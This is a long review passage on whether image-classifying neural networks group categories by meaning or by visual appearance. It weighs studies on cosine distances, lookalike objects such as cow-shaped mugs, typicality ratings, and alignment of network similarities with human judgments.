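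Chouman and colleagues trained their network with the correct label for every image until it classified 84.66% of new images correctly. They write that the two groups "emerge without supervision", but only the labels "vehicle" and "animal" were missing. The result therefore supports the same claim as Huang and colleagues' result, and can't show what a network would do without class labels.

Filter responses are never negative, so even unrelated lists of them have a fairly high cosine similarity. For lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75, so a value of 0.72 between vehicles and animals doesn't show that they have much in common. The lists also describe whole classes, so they don't show how often a single photograph of a truck lies closer to a car than to a dog.

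Another of their experiments hints at the cause. They amplified the filters that favour one class to try to make the network mistake other images for it. No setting they tried made the network mistake an airplane for an automobile. They attribute this to filters that respond to both, because both have metallic surfaces and geometric shapes. If they are right, the vehicles lie close together because of how they look.

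In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the distance between two classes by the cosine distance between the weights a network uses to calculate their scores. They averaged this distance over ten ImageNet classifiers, five convolutional networks and five Vision Transformers. Related classes lay close together in all ten networks, though the exact order of neighbours varied.

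In the averaged distances, hens were among birds, coral reefs among sea creatures and holsters among weapons. A taxonomy would not group coral reefs with animals or holsters with weapons. They are presumably close because they often appear in the same photographs. Backgrounds have a similar effect. When Bersch and colleagues removed the object from a photograph and filled in the gap, six representative networks still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, compared with 2.9% by chance. Scenery alone can therefore point a network towards related classes, although the experiment with white backgrounds suggests that objects alone can too.

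### How appearance could produce the same order

A system that records nothing but visible features can reproduce a taxonomy perfectly. Suppose that it has three features for each of four classes:

- Tabby: fur, four legs, stripes
- Collie: fur, four legs, long snout
- Convertible: wheels, windscreen, open top
- Minivan: wheels, windscreen, sliding door

The tabby and the collie share two of their three features, as do the convertible and the minivan, so each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.67. Each animal has a similarity of 0 with each vehicle. These similarities have a correlation of 1 with a table showing which classes belong to the same broad category, although nobody gave the system the categories "animal" and "vehicle" and it contains only visible features.

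Real categories are less tidy, but the same reasoning gives a simple rule. If similarity in a network depends on meaning only through appearance, and the relationships are linear, then:

r(network, meaning) = r(network, appearance) × r(appearance, meaning)

If the two correlations on the right had the made-up values 0.8 and 0.7, their product would be 0.56, the figure that Huang and colleagues found. So a correlation with WordNet can't show on its own that a network represents meaning. This one shows only that, if appearance is the whole explanation, appearance and WordNet must have a correlation of at least 0.56 for these classes.

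Appearance also explains some details that meaning does not. Animals that are close in WordNet tend to be biological relatives with similar bodies, while WordNet groups many artefacts by function. That would explain why the match was better for living things than for artefacts. Appearance would also explain the weak match in AlexNet's first layer, whose filters respond to little more than edges and colours.

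Huang and colleagues accept much of this. They conclude that perceptual similarity and the task both shaped the order, and suggest that related classes lie close because they share features. To test the influence of the task, they trained AlexNet to sort the same photographs into either two groups (living things and artefacts) or 19. In the first four layers, class similarities in both networks were nearly the same as in a network trained on 1,000 classes, with correlations above 0.89. Near the output, the correlation was still 0.89 for the network with 19 groups but fell to 0.65 for the one with two. The order in the early layers therefore came largely from the images, while the labels affected how much detail remained in the late layers.

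In *Unpacking similarity effects in visual memory search*, Shang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) measured how closely appearance and meaning were related in a set of 1,020 pictures, with 17 examples each of 30 kinds of animate thing and 30 kinds of inanimate object. For visual similarity, they correlated the activations that two pictures produced in AlexNet. For semantic similarity, they used word2vec, which represents words as vectors that lie close together if the words occur in similar contexts.

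Across the 1,770 pairs of kinds, the correlation between semantic and visual similarity rose from 0.07 in AlexNet's first layer to 0.43 in the sixth. But some pairs were exceptions. Frogs and rabbits had a semantic similarity of 0.40, far above the average of 0.17 for two kinds in the same broad group, but their visual similarity in the sixth layer was only 0.07. In that layer, the two most similar pictures of different kinds of things showed a fish and a bow tie.

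Shang and colleagues treat similarity in AlexNet as a measure of appearance, whereas Huang and colleagues treat it as a sign of semantic relations. The correlation of 0.43 between AlexNet's similarities and word-based similarities is compatible with both interpretations. Each measure helped predict how long 60 participants took to recognise that an object was not among those they had memorised, even after the researchers controlled for the other. Words evidently carry some information that AlexNet's similarities lack about how people relate objects.

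Meaning and appearance can also be confused in research on the brain. According to *Untangling the Animacy Organization of Occipitotemporal Cortex*, part of the human visual cortex ranks animals by how closely their faces and bodies resemble human ones, although the ranking seems to follow taxonomy.

### Slugs and wooden spoons

Researchers need pictures in which appearance and category vary independently to separate the two explanations. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used two such sets of greyscale pictures on plain backgrounds. Set A had 32 pictures, half of animals and half of other things. Half of each group were elongated and half compact, so a slug had the same general shape as a wooden spoon, and a guinea pig the same as a squash. Set B had 54 pictures that combined six categories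 (animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools) with nine shapes.

Using GIST, the descriptor of coarse image layout, they trained a classifier to tell animals from other things in pictures of one shape, then tested it on pictures of the other shape. It was right 37.5% of the time on set A, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier for the six categories of set B was right 10% of the time, where guessing would give 17%. Layout therefore gave no usable clue to the category, although it predicted shape well (87.5% for set A and 69% for set B).

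People then arranged the pictures on a screen, once by shape and once by meaning. In set B the two arrangements were almost uncorrelated (0.006). In set A the correlation was 0.475, even though the pictures had been chosen to keep shape and meaning unrelated. Zeman and colleagues therefore used partial correlations for set A, which remove what the two arrangements have in common.

They compared these arrangements with distances in every layer of four pretrained networks. In most cases, the correlation with shape was already above chance in the first layer. The correlation with category stayed around or below chance through most of each network, then rose in the last few layers and peaked in the last one. The table shows the correlations in the last layer.

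| Network | Set A, shape | Set A, category | Set B, shape | Set B, category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet (a version of AlexNet) | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The article's text gives a range of 0.34 to 0.42 for category in set A, but this excludes the article's own value of 0.22 for ResNet-50.

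Zeman and colleagues conclude that the networks represent category independently of shape. The effect is real but modest, since squaring the correlations suggests that category accounts for 5% to 18% of the variation in how the distances rank. Some of the remaining variation may be noise in the human judgements, especially for set A, which only four people rated. Still, in CaffeNet shape mattered more than category for both sets, even in the layer that outputs the class scores.

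The appearance account could still be right, because the experiment controlled only one aspect of appearance, overall shape. A slug and a wooden spoon may have similar outlines, but a slug has moist, wrinkled skin and tentacles, while a spoon has a smooth surface and wood grain. GIST is too coarse to capture most of these details. Convolutional networks rely most on this kind of detail, as Burgert and colleagues showed with shuffled images, and can largely do without the overall shape that the experiment matched.

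### Round and elongated animals

Verosky and Cheung (2024) controlled appearance more tightly in a study reported in the conference abstract *Characteristics of the emergence of category selectivity in convolutional neural networks*. They used greyscale pictures of round and elongated animals and objects, with 12 to 16 kinds of animal or object in each group and 16 pictures of each kind. They also evened out low-level visual properties, so that animals and objects of the same shape had comparable image statistics. They tested one ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and another pretrained on images with captions.

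Both networks distinguished animals from objects with 92% to 98% accuracy. As in the study by Zeman and colleagues, their layers reflected shape first and category only towards the end. But Verosky and Cheung also looked at animals and objects separately, and found that the networks represented pictures of animals similarly from the early layers onwards, but pictures of objects only in the late layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns, so the animals may still have shared some simple visual features despite the matching.

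When the pictures contained only fine detail or only coarse detail, the networks' accuracy fell sharply, to between 53% and 80%, where guessing would give about 50%. Shape dominated the distances in every layer. People can still tell animals from objects in such pictures. If the networks had a concept of an animal that didn't depend on particular visual details, their accuracy should have fallen less. But the filtered pictures look unlike anything in ordinary training, and a network that fails to extract the right features can't apply even an abstract concept to them.

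### Cow-shaped mugs

The most striking evidence for the semantic account comes from objects made to look like animals. *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used nine sets of three pictures, each with an animal, an ordinary object and an object of the same type shaped like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The cow-shaped mug should lie near the cow if appearance determines the grouping, and near the ordinary mug if meaning does.

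In the last layers of VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, the animal lookalikes grouped mainly with the ordinary objects. People who arranged the pictures by similarity mostly did the same. But in brain scans, activity in the part of the visual cortex that represents objects grouped the lookalikes with the animals, even while participants reported that the pictures did not show living animals. On this test, appearance seems to affect grouping less in the networks than in the visual cortex.

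However, a cow mug also looks like a mug, with a handle, a rim, a glazed surface and no fur. The experiment sets one kind of visual resemblance against another, so it can't show that the networks didn't use appearance. ImageNet also has a class for coffee mugs, and training on it rewards a network for recognising mugs whatever their decoration.

In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tested how far the grouping depends on such training. They used 99 pictures, including those from the earlier study, with 33 each of animals, ordinary objects and lookalikes. They retrained the last two layers of a pretrained AlexNet on other pictures with different labels. The table shows how closely the distances in the last layer matched two ideal arrangements, one grouping the lookalikes with the objects and the other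 grouping them with the animals.

| Training of AlexNet | Lookalikes among objects | Lookalikes among animals |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Retrained with lookalikes labelled as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Retrained on animals and objects, without lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Retrained on faces, bodies and objects, without lookalikes | 0.48 | 0.01 |

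Changing the label of the lookalikes was enough to reverse the grouping. The earlier layers stayed the same, so their features must allow either arrangement. Retraining the network with only two outputs somewhat exaggerates the reversal, because it pushes pictures towards two extremes. But Duyck and colleagues found the same trend, with smaller effects, in the layer before.

In the last two rows, where the new labels don't determine the grouping, the lookalikes still grouped with the objects, so they must lack some visible property that the networks use to recognise animals. That property remains unknown. Fur and other textures are an obvious candidate, but the lookalikes did not move to the animals when Duyck and colleagues tried to make networks rely more on shape than on texture. Nor did they move in networks with feedback connections or with training that involved language.

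It also remains unclear why the human visual cortex does the opposite. In *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) found that the animal-like response to such objects appears soon after a person sees the picture, so a lack of feedback in the networks is unlikely to explain the difference. Duyck and colleagues suggest that people learn to treat animal-shaped toys and ornaments as animals, much as their retrained network did.

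### Does "semantic" mean more than "predictive of the label"?

When images are matched for overall shape, category has little or no measurable influence on the distances between them through most of a network. In the last layer, category correlates with those distances at 0.22 to 0.42, and there is still enough information to tell animals from objects more than 90% of the time.

A convolutional network receives only pixels, so two identical images always produce identical activation vectors. Anything it represents about a category therefore depends on some aspect of appearance, and no experiment could isolate meaning by matching appearance completely. The useful question is whether the network weights all visible similarities equally or gives more weight to those that correlate with category.

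The late layers clearly group images by more than general visual resemblance. A slug and a wooden spoon start out close together and end up further apart, because features that separate animals from tools help the network to predict its labels and their common outline doesn't. Learning to predict labels can also bring related categories together, even when the labels contain no information about how the categories are related. Fur helps to identify both tabbies and collies, so a network that needs to recognise both will use some of the same features for each, which places them close together.

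Bersch and colleagues offer a way to separate this predictive similarity from both meaning and general resemblance. They made 953,862 composite pictures by pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds from photographs of other classes. They then tested whether 35 networks recognised an object less often when its class was further from the background's class. With distances based on classifier weights, average accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points from the nearest classes to the furthest. It also fell in networks that were not used to calculate the distances.

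The pattern did not hold when Bersch and colleagues measured distance by meaning. As the number of steps between two classes in WordNet increased, accuracy first fell and then rose. When they instead used CLIP's text encoder to calculate distances between the class names, accuracy again fell at first, then rose above its starting level.

The pattern also did not hold for general visual resemblance. Bersch and colleagues calculated distances between classes in two ways, both using features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels. When they trained a linear classifier on the features with ImageNet's labels and compared its weights, accuracy fell by 10.2 points from the nearest classes to the furthest. When they compared the photographs' features directly, accuracy was 2.2 points higher for the furthest classes than for the nearest. They conclude that their distances measure "shared discriminative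 visual class structure", meaning the visible differences that separate labelled classes.

It is not very surprising that distances from classifiers predict classifiers' errors better than other distances do. The experiment also covers only one kind of error, in which an object competes with its background. But it shows that closeness in a classifier can differ from closeness in WordNet, even though the two are substantially correlated. For these networks, "semantic" seems to mean that visible features are organised by how well they predict the labels.

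A network would meet a stricter standard if it grouped things that neither look alike nor share features useful for predicting its labels. Frogs and rabbits are a fair test because people know that both are animals, but they were hardly similar in AlexNet. Training on the label "animal" would probably bring them together, as it did with the lookalikes, but the relation would then come from the people who wrote the labels. Such training would not help a network recognize a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, because the photograph doesn't show the animal's history.

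## Do the clusters have the structure of human categories?

ImageNet's labels and WordNet's hierarchy record how people have sorted things, but human categories have more structure than a list of members. People judge some members to be better examples than others, some pairs of members to be more alike, and some categories to be closer to each other. Researchers have collected all of these judgments and compared them with networks' scores and distances.

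### Good and poor examples

Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, asked 30 people how well photographs fitted their idea of a category. They used 16 varied photographs for each of eight ImageNet classes: bananas, bathtubs, coffee mugs, envelopes, pillows, soap dispensers, table lamps and teapots. None came from ImageNet's training set. They used a network's score for the correct class as its typicality rating, which treats the class's weights as a kind of prototype.

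Within a category, the average rank correlation between the networks' ratings and people's was 0.67 for AlexNet, 0.67 for the similar network OverFeat, and 0.63 for GoogLeNet. The ratings from two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92, which is roughly the best any model could do. A classifier that used SIFT, a hand-designed descriptor of small image patches, reached only 0.28.

The agreement varied widely between categories. It was between 0.73 and 0.82 for bananas but between 0.07 and 0.38 for teapots. With 16 images, a rank correlation below about 0.5 could plausibly be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that the networks ranked teapots as people do.

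Some of the disagreements have fairly clear causes. People gave the highest ratings to yellow bananas without spots, while OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly. Most real bananas aren't perfect, so people may have been comparing the photographs with an ideal rather than an average. People also rated bed pillows higher than decorative ones, while OverFeat rated the decorative ones higher, perhaps because ImageNet has few photographs of bed pillows.

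Lake and colleagues also measured typicality directly in activation space. They averaged the activation vectors of a class's 1,300 training images and calculated how close each new image was to this average. The match with people's ratings rose steadily from the early layers to the last, so an image's distance from the centre of its late-layer cluster partly reflects how good an example of the class people think it is. The match is weaker than the one Rosch and Mervis found with lists of attributes, many of which aren't visible in a photograph.

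### Similarity between members

Typicality compares each image with the category as a whole. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) compared images with one another in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*. They collected six sets of 120 photographs: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables, and a mix of different kinds of things. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs from the same set on a scale from 0 to 10, giving ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set.

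For the networks, they calculated similarity from the last hidden layer:

s(i, j) = Σ w(k) f(i, k) f(j, k)

Here f(i, k) is the activation of unit k for image i, and w(k) is a weight for that unit. They first set every weight to 1, then searched for the weights that best predicted people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights.

Suppose one unit detects stripes and another detects hooves. A tiger activates only the first, a horse only the second, and a zebra both. If both units have a weight of 1 in the similarity calculation, the zebra is as similar to the tiger as to the horse. Raising the hoof unit's weight to 3 makes the zebra three times as similar to the horse as to the tiger, although the network's response to each picture stays the same.

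The table shows the share of the variation in people's ratings that VGG, the best of the networks, explained. The last column shows how reliable the ratings were.

| Images | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Fitted weights, new images | Reliability of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Automobiles | 51% | 79% | 58% | 83% |
| Mixed | 37% | 72% | 54% | 70% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% | 62% |
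| Fruits | 27% | 53% | 36% | 57% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% | 65% |

The figures for new images are a fairer test of the fitted weights than those in the column before, which come from new pairs of images already used in the fitting. For example, the weights might be tested on a lemon and a lime after the researchers had fitted them to ratings of the same lemon with many other fruits. With new images, the weights still helped in every set, though only slightly for automobiles.

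In people's ratings, the animals formed distinct clusters and a sensible family tree. The network's similarities had neither with equal weights but both with fitted weights. This seems to conflict with the agreement Huang and colleagues found between AlexNet and WordNet, but they averaged 50 photographs of each class, which removes most of the variation within classes, whereas Peterson and colleagues compared single photographs.

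Peterson and colleagues compare the weights to attention. A network trained on ImageNet has to separate 1,000 very different classes, while someone comparing two fruits can ignore everything that fruits have in common. On this reading, the network has the right features, and only their weights need to change.

Weights fitted to one set did not work when applied to another. Weights fitted to fruits explained only 14% of the variation for animals, much less than equal weights did, and every other transfer also made the fit worse. Attention could explain this too, since people may attend to different things in fruits and animals. But it means that no correction learned from only one kind of thing gives the network's space the structure of human similarity. When the researchers fitted the same weights to all six sets together, the explained variation rose from 30% to 60%.

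They also report figures of 53% to 63% for weights fitted to five sets with the sixth left out. If these figures describe the left-out set, they are surprisingly high, because the figure for furniture is 62%, while weights fitted to furniture itself explained only 35% for new photographs of furniture. The figure is lowest when animals, the easiest set, are left out, as we would expect if the figures described the five remaining sets.

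A second experiment tested whether the fitted weights produce categories that people find natural. The researchers used the weights to divide new photographs into two, three or four clusters, and 2,880 people had to learn by trial and error which photograph belonged to which cluster. People learned the clusters more easily with fitted weights than with equal weights, and clusters from older hand-designed descriptors were much harder to learn than either. For animals, the fitted weights separated primates from four-legged animals and no longer put small land animals with sea creatures.

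### An average or many examples?

Psychologists have long debated whether people compare a new thing with a category's average (a prototype model) or with many remembered members (an exemplar model). The two models can produce very different results when a category has several groups. In the telephone example from the section on measurement, dial telephones are at (1, 1) and smartphones are at (3, 3), so the average is (2, 2). If similarity is e^(−d), where d is the squared distance, a prototype model gives an object at (2, 2) a similarity of 1 and a real dial telephone only 0.14. An exemplar model that adds up the similarities to one telephone of each type gives the dial telephone 1.00 and the object in the middle only 0.27.

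*Capturing human categorization of natural images* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) tested both models on 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, using 511,400 decisions from 2,570 people, about 50 for each photograph. People agreed about most photographs, but some were ambiguous, such as a blurry shape that could be a bird or an airplane. The models had to predict what share of people would choose each of the ten categories.

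The features used affected how well people's choices could be predicted far more than the type of model did. Features from two convolutional networks trained with labels predicted those choices well, unlike raw pixels, edge descriptors and features from a network trained without labels to generate images. With the better features, prototype models that could weight each feature did about as well as exemplar models, which compared each photograph with all 1,000 members of every category. The best prototype model was also about two percentage points better at predicting people's second most common choice.

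This was surprising because exemplar models had usually performed better in laboratory studies with simple artificial shapes. Battleday and colleagues showed in simulations that the number of dimensions can explain the difference. A simple boundary is usually enough to separate categories when there are many dimensions, but it often can't separate complicated categories when there are few, which gives an exemplar model an advantage.

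The result suggests that an average describes these categories well in activation space, but it's weaker evidence about the categories in people's minds. The two networks had learned the same ten categories from labels, and their training favours simple boundaries between classes. Battleday and colleagues raise this problem and point out that prototype models also matched exemplar models on pixels and edge descriptors. But neither type of model predicted people's categorizations well from those features, so that tie is weak evidence. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), an earlier study of only birds and planes, found that an exemplar model did slightly better than several prototype models.

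### How much do people rely on broad categories?

Networks and people differ more consistently in how they arrange categories relative to one another. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues, 2017) used 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and artefacts on a grey background. Sixteen people spent an hour arranging the pictures on a screen so that similar things were close together. Their arrangements had four main clusters: humans, other animals, natural objects and artefacts.

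To find out what explained these judgments, the researchers used other people's descriptions of the same pictures. Some descriptions named visible features, such as "eye", "red" or "curved". Others named categories, which could be narrow ("great dane"), basic ("face") or broad ("living"). The researchers used each set of descriptions, and each layer of AlexNet and VGG-16, to predict how similar people would find two pictures. In every case, they fitted weights and tested them on pictures left out of the fitting.

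Each network's last layer predicted the judgments better than its other layers. AlexNet's last layer did better than all the models built from visible features, and VGG-16's did better than all except the one that combined every feature. But basic and broad categories predicted the judgments better than any layer of either network, and adding a network's features to the category descriptions did not improve the predictions.

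The task probably strengthened the effect of categories. Fifteen of the 16 participants said afterwards that they had arranged the pictures by category, and most said they had used shape and colour only to arrange pictures within a category. People who had to find a particular object quickly might have judged similarity differently. Still, even after reweighting, the broad categories affected the networks' distances less than they affected these participants' judgements.

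Networks that classified images more accurately were no better at predicting human judgments. VGG-16 predicted the similarity judgments about as well as AlexNet, although it misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet photographs and AlexNet misclassified 42.6%. Lake and colleagues found that GoogLeNet predicted typicality no better than AlexNet, despite being much more accurate at classification.

### Are the networks' dimensions more visual?

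Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind such differences. They used 4.7 million human judgments from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. In each trial, a person saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a car, most people would pick the car, which means they find the cat and dog the most similar pair.

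The researchers then gave VGG-16 the same task. For each set of three photographs, they found the two with the most similar activation vectors in the penultimate layer and counted the third as the network's choice. From 20 million such choices, an algorithm found 70 dimensions that together predicted them. It found 68 for people. Each dimension gives every object a value of zero or more, and most objects have high values on only a few.

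Two experts then looked at the images with high values on each dimension and judged whether the dimension was mainly visual, such as "round" or "green", mainly semantic, such as "food-related", or a mixture. They did not know which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while more of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks also had more visual or mixed dimensions than people. The difference was smaller in CLIP, which learned from images with captions.

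These ratings describe only how a set of images looks to an expert. An experiment that compared individual dimensions shows the difference more clearly. VGG-16 and people both had a dimension for animals. The human dimension was high for animals in general, including some for which the network's value was very low. The network's dimension was also high for some natural objects and for cages and mesh, perhaps because many photographs of animals show them behind wire. Someone who looked only at the images with the highest values could easily have thought the two dimensions were the same.

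Similarities calculated from the network's dimensions had a correlation of 0.55 with those calculated from people's dimensions. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of what the network could explain about the human similarities, so the agreement did not come from just a few shared dimensions. Removing dimensions one at a time showed which mattered most for each choice. In many trials, the network and people chose the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions.

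One possible explanation is that class labels are the wrong thing to learn from. In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh, Huang and colleagues trained two AlexNets on the same 330,000 images in 86 categories. One learned to output the category and the other a list of the object's semantic features. The second network's similarities matched people's better, which is not surprising, because its training gave it much more information about how the categories are related.

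### Training on eight classes

*Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) found that networks can also match people better when trained on labels that contain much less information. Mehta and Bonner trained networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs but replaced the 1,000 classes with 2 to 64 broad ones.

They made most of these classes automatically. They took the activation vectors of all the photographs in an already trained network and found the direction in which the vectors varied most. They split the photographs at the median along this direction, which gave two classes. A second split, along the direction with the next most variation, gave four, and a third gave eight. With vectors from CLIP, the first split roughly divided natural things from artefacts. An eight-class label carries at most three bits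 of information about a photograph, while a label from 1,000 classes can carry almost ten.

The main networks resembled AlexNet and differed only in their training labels. To compare them with people, Mehta and Bonner used the 4.7 million human judgments from THINGS. For each network, they averaged the activations over all the photographs of each object and calculated the distances between the 1,854 objects. They chose the best layer using 370 of the objects, then measured agreement with people on the other 1,484 as the rank correlation between the two tables of distances.

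Networks trained on eight classes agreed with people better than the network trained on 1,000 classes. The network whose eight classes came from CLIP agreed with people better than every pretrained network in the comparison, including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, DINOv3 and CLIP itself. It agreed better than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the objects. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer also matched people at least as well when trained on broad classes as when trained on 1,000.

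The amount of training data mattered surprisingly little. A network trained on broad classes with only 10,000 photographs agreed with people better than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million. Mehta and Bonner also compared the networks with activity in high-level visual areas of human and monkey brains, and training on eight classes was enough to match or exceed the 1,000-class network.

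The benefit of using a few broad classes depends on how the images are divided. When Mehta and Bonner made the classes from raw pixels, which separated the images by simple differences in colour and layout, the trained networks matched activity in those brain areas less well than an untrained network did.

The plots of the networks' activation vectors suggest why broad classes help. Animals, food and vehicles formed distinct groups in the eight-class network, as they did in people's judgments, but were much less distinct in the 1,000-class network. The 1,000-class network still contained information about the broad groups, but other differences had more influence on the distances between its activation vectors. This fits the results of Jozwik and colleagues, and the way ResNet-152's broad clusters of animals and artefacts broke up near the output.

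To test whether training on eight broad classes simply removes detail, Mehta and Bonner kept only the few directions with the most variation in each network. When they kept at least three directions, the eight-class network still matched people better than the 1,000-class network did, so reducing the 1,000-class network to its broadest differences does not produce the same arrangement.

The result is impressive, but it mainly concerns relations between broad groups. If the objects fell into eight equal groups, about seven in eight of the more than one million pairs tested would join objects from different groups, so whether a gorilla is closer to a chimpanzee than to a dog would have little effect on the score. Mehta and Bonner also report better agreement within each of ten groups, such as living things and food, but those scores still come from comparing each member with all the other objects,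 not only those in its own group.

Because the test averages the photographs of each object, it also can't show whether single photographs cluster as people would expect. Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising narrower categories requires further learning. They did not test whether the differences between their networks and the pretrained ones were statistically significant.

### Where did the broad classes come from?

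The best set of eight classes came from CLIP, which had learned from captions written by people. The new networks may therefore have matched people because their labels passed on human knowledge from those captions. The small number of classes doesn't rule this out. Eight classes give only three bits of information per photograph, but choosing which three bits to use may take a good deal of knowledge.

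Mehta and Bonner also grouped ImageNet's classes into eight without using a trained network's activations. They sorted them by whether the thing is natural or manufactured, whether it is small enough to hold in a hand, and whether it belongs indoors or outdoors. They used a language model to draft the answers, then corrected them. The network trained on these eight classes matched people's similarity judgments better than the 1,000-class network, though slightly less well than the network trained on CLIP's eight classes. Networks trained on broad WordNet categories also did better than the 1,000-class network when there were at least ten categories.

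These results show that CLIP isn't necessary, but human knowledge may still be necessary. People chose the three questions, partly because earlier research had found that the human visual system responds to those differences, and WordNet is also a human classification.

Labels from DINOv3, a Vision Transformer trained without class labels or captions, are better evidence on this point. Networks trained on eight or more classes from DINOv3 also matched people better than the 1,000-class network did, but with two or four classes the improvement was not significant. A network can therefore find some suitable broad divisions from images alone, although people still influenced those divisions indirectly by choosing ImageNet's photographs.

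### Training on people's judgments

A more direct way to make a network agree with people is to train it on their judgments. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted already trained models to fit human similarity judgments. They then tested the models on odd-one-out questions at three levels, from broad differences between categories to finer differences within them.

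Every model improved. In one of the three settings, the adjusted models agreed with people's answers more often than people agreed with one another (89.21% of the time). The models could do this without understanding similarity better than people, because the correct answer to each question was the one that most people gave. If nine out of ten people choose the car as the odd one out, a model that also chooses the car is right, while the tenth person is wrong.

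Good agreement is expected after this training, so it can't show that a network would arrive at human categories by itself. The improvement on finer differences is more informative, because the human judgments used for training mostly reflected broad categories and the models had not learned the finer differences directly. Broad and fine similarity must therefore be connected, either in the models' original features or in the images.

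Mehta and Bonner did not train their networks on similarity judgments, which makes their result better evidence that human-like structure can arise from learning to classify. But this structure arose only with a suitable choice of classes. The usual 1,000 classes, which people also chose, produced a worse match.

### What can agreement with people show?

Many researchers interpret these correlations as evidence that networks and people organise categories similarly. Lake and colleagues conclude that networks learn graded categories, at least for some everyday objects. Peterson and colleagues suggest that the gap between networks and people "may be even smaller than we think", because a simple change of weights removes much of it.

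Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, reject this kind of inference. They point out that a digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, although the two work in completely different ways. Similarly, a network could predict people's judgments without using any of the features people use. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs. Cats share a shape, a texture and typical surroundings, so a network that relied on fur and a person who relied on shape could produce much the same clusters.

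Bowers and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, in a position that depended on the category, and networks learned to classify the photographs by the patch. The researchers chose the positions so that the distances between patches resembled the distances between categories in a monkey's visual cortex. These networks matched the monkey's brain about as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did, as measured by representational similarity analysis.

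Suppose the patch is 1 centimetre from the left edge in photographs of cats, 2 centimetres in photographs of dogs and 9 centimetres in photographs of cars. A network that measured only the position of the patch would place cats close to dogs and both far from cars. It would rank the similarities between these categories in the same order as a person would, without representing anything about animals or vehicles.

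The experiment shows that the score alone can't rule out such a trick. It doesn't show that ordinary networks agree with people this way, because someone had to choose the positions to match the brain. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* reports that a small and unrepresentative group of units can be enough to make two systems look alike. According to *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024), different measures of similarity link a network to the brain through different mechanisms, and the method doesn't show which mechanism matters for recognising objects.

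How serious the objection is depends on what the correlation is meant to show. The correlation is direct evidence that a network arranges categories roughly as people do, because that claim is about the arrangement itself. The patch network would place cats near dogs, as long as every photograph had its patch. But the correlation is weak evidence that the network and people use the same features, as the animal dimension that also responds to cages illustrates.

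Even the arrangement of the clusters may match human categories only for the kinds of image tested. Bowers and colleagues cite work showing that networks and people often make mistakes on different images. One test used pictures reduced to their edges and compared people's errors with those of the ten networks that ranked highest on a popular benchmark of similarity to the brain. Agreement was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People can still recognise most of these pictures, so their categories evidently include images that the networks' clusters leave out.

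Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one property of the images at a time and compare the effects on networks and people. Mehta and Bonner only partly meet this demand. They changed one property of the networks, the labels, and so showed that broad labels improve the match. But they did not change the images in a way that would show which visual features are responsible.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an experiment that does change the images. The objects consisted of a few parts, and a network seemed to classify them as well as people did. But when the researchers swapped the upper and lower parts, people changed their answers and the network did not. The network had learned the parts but not how they were arranged, which was not apparent from its answers to the original images.
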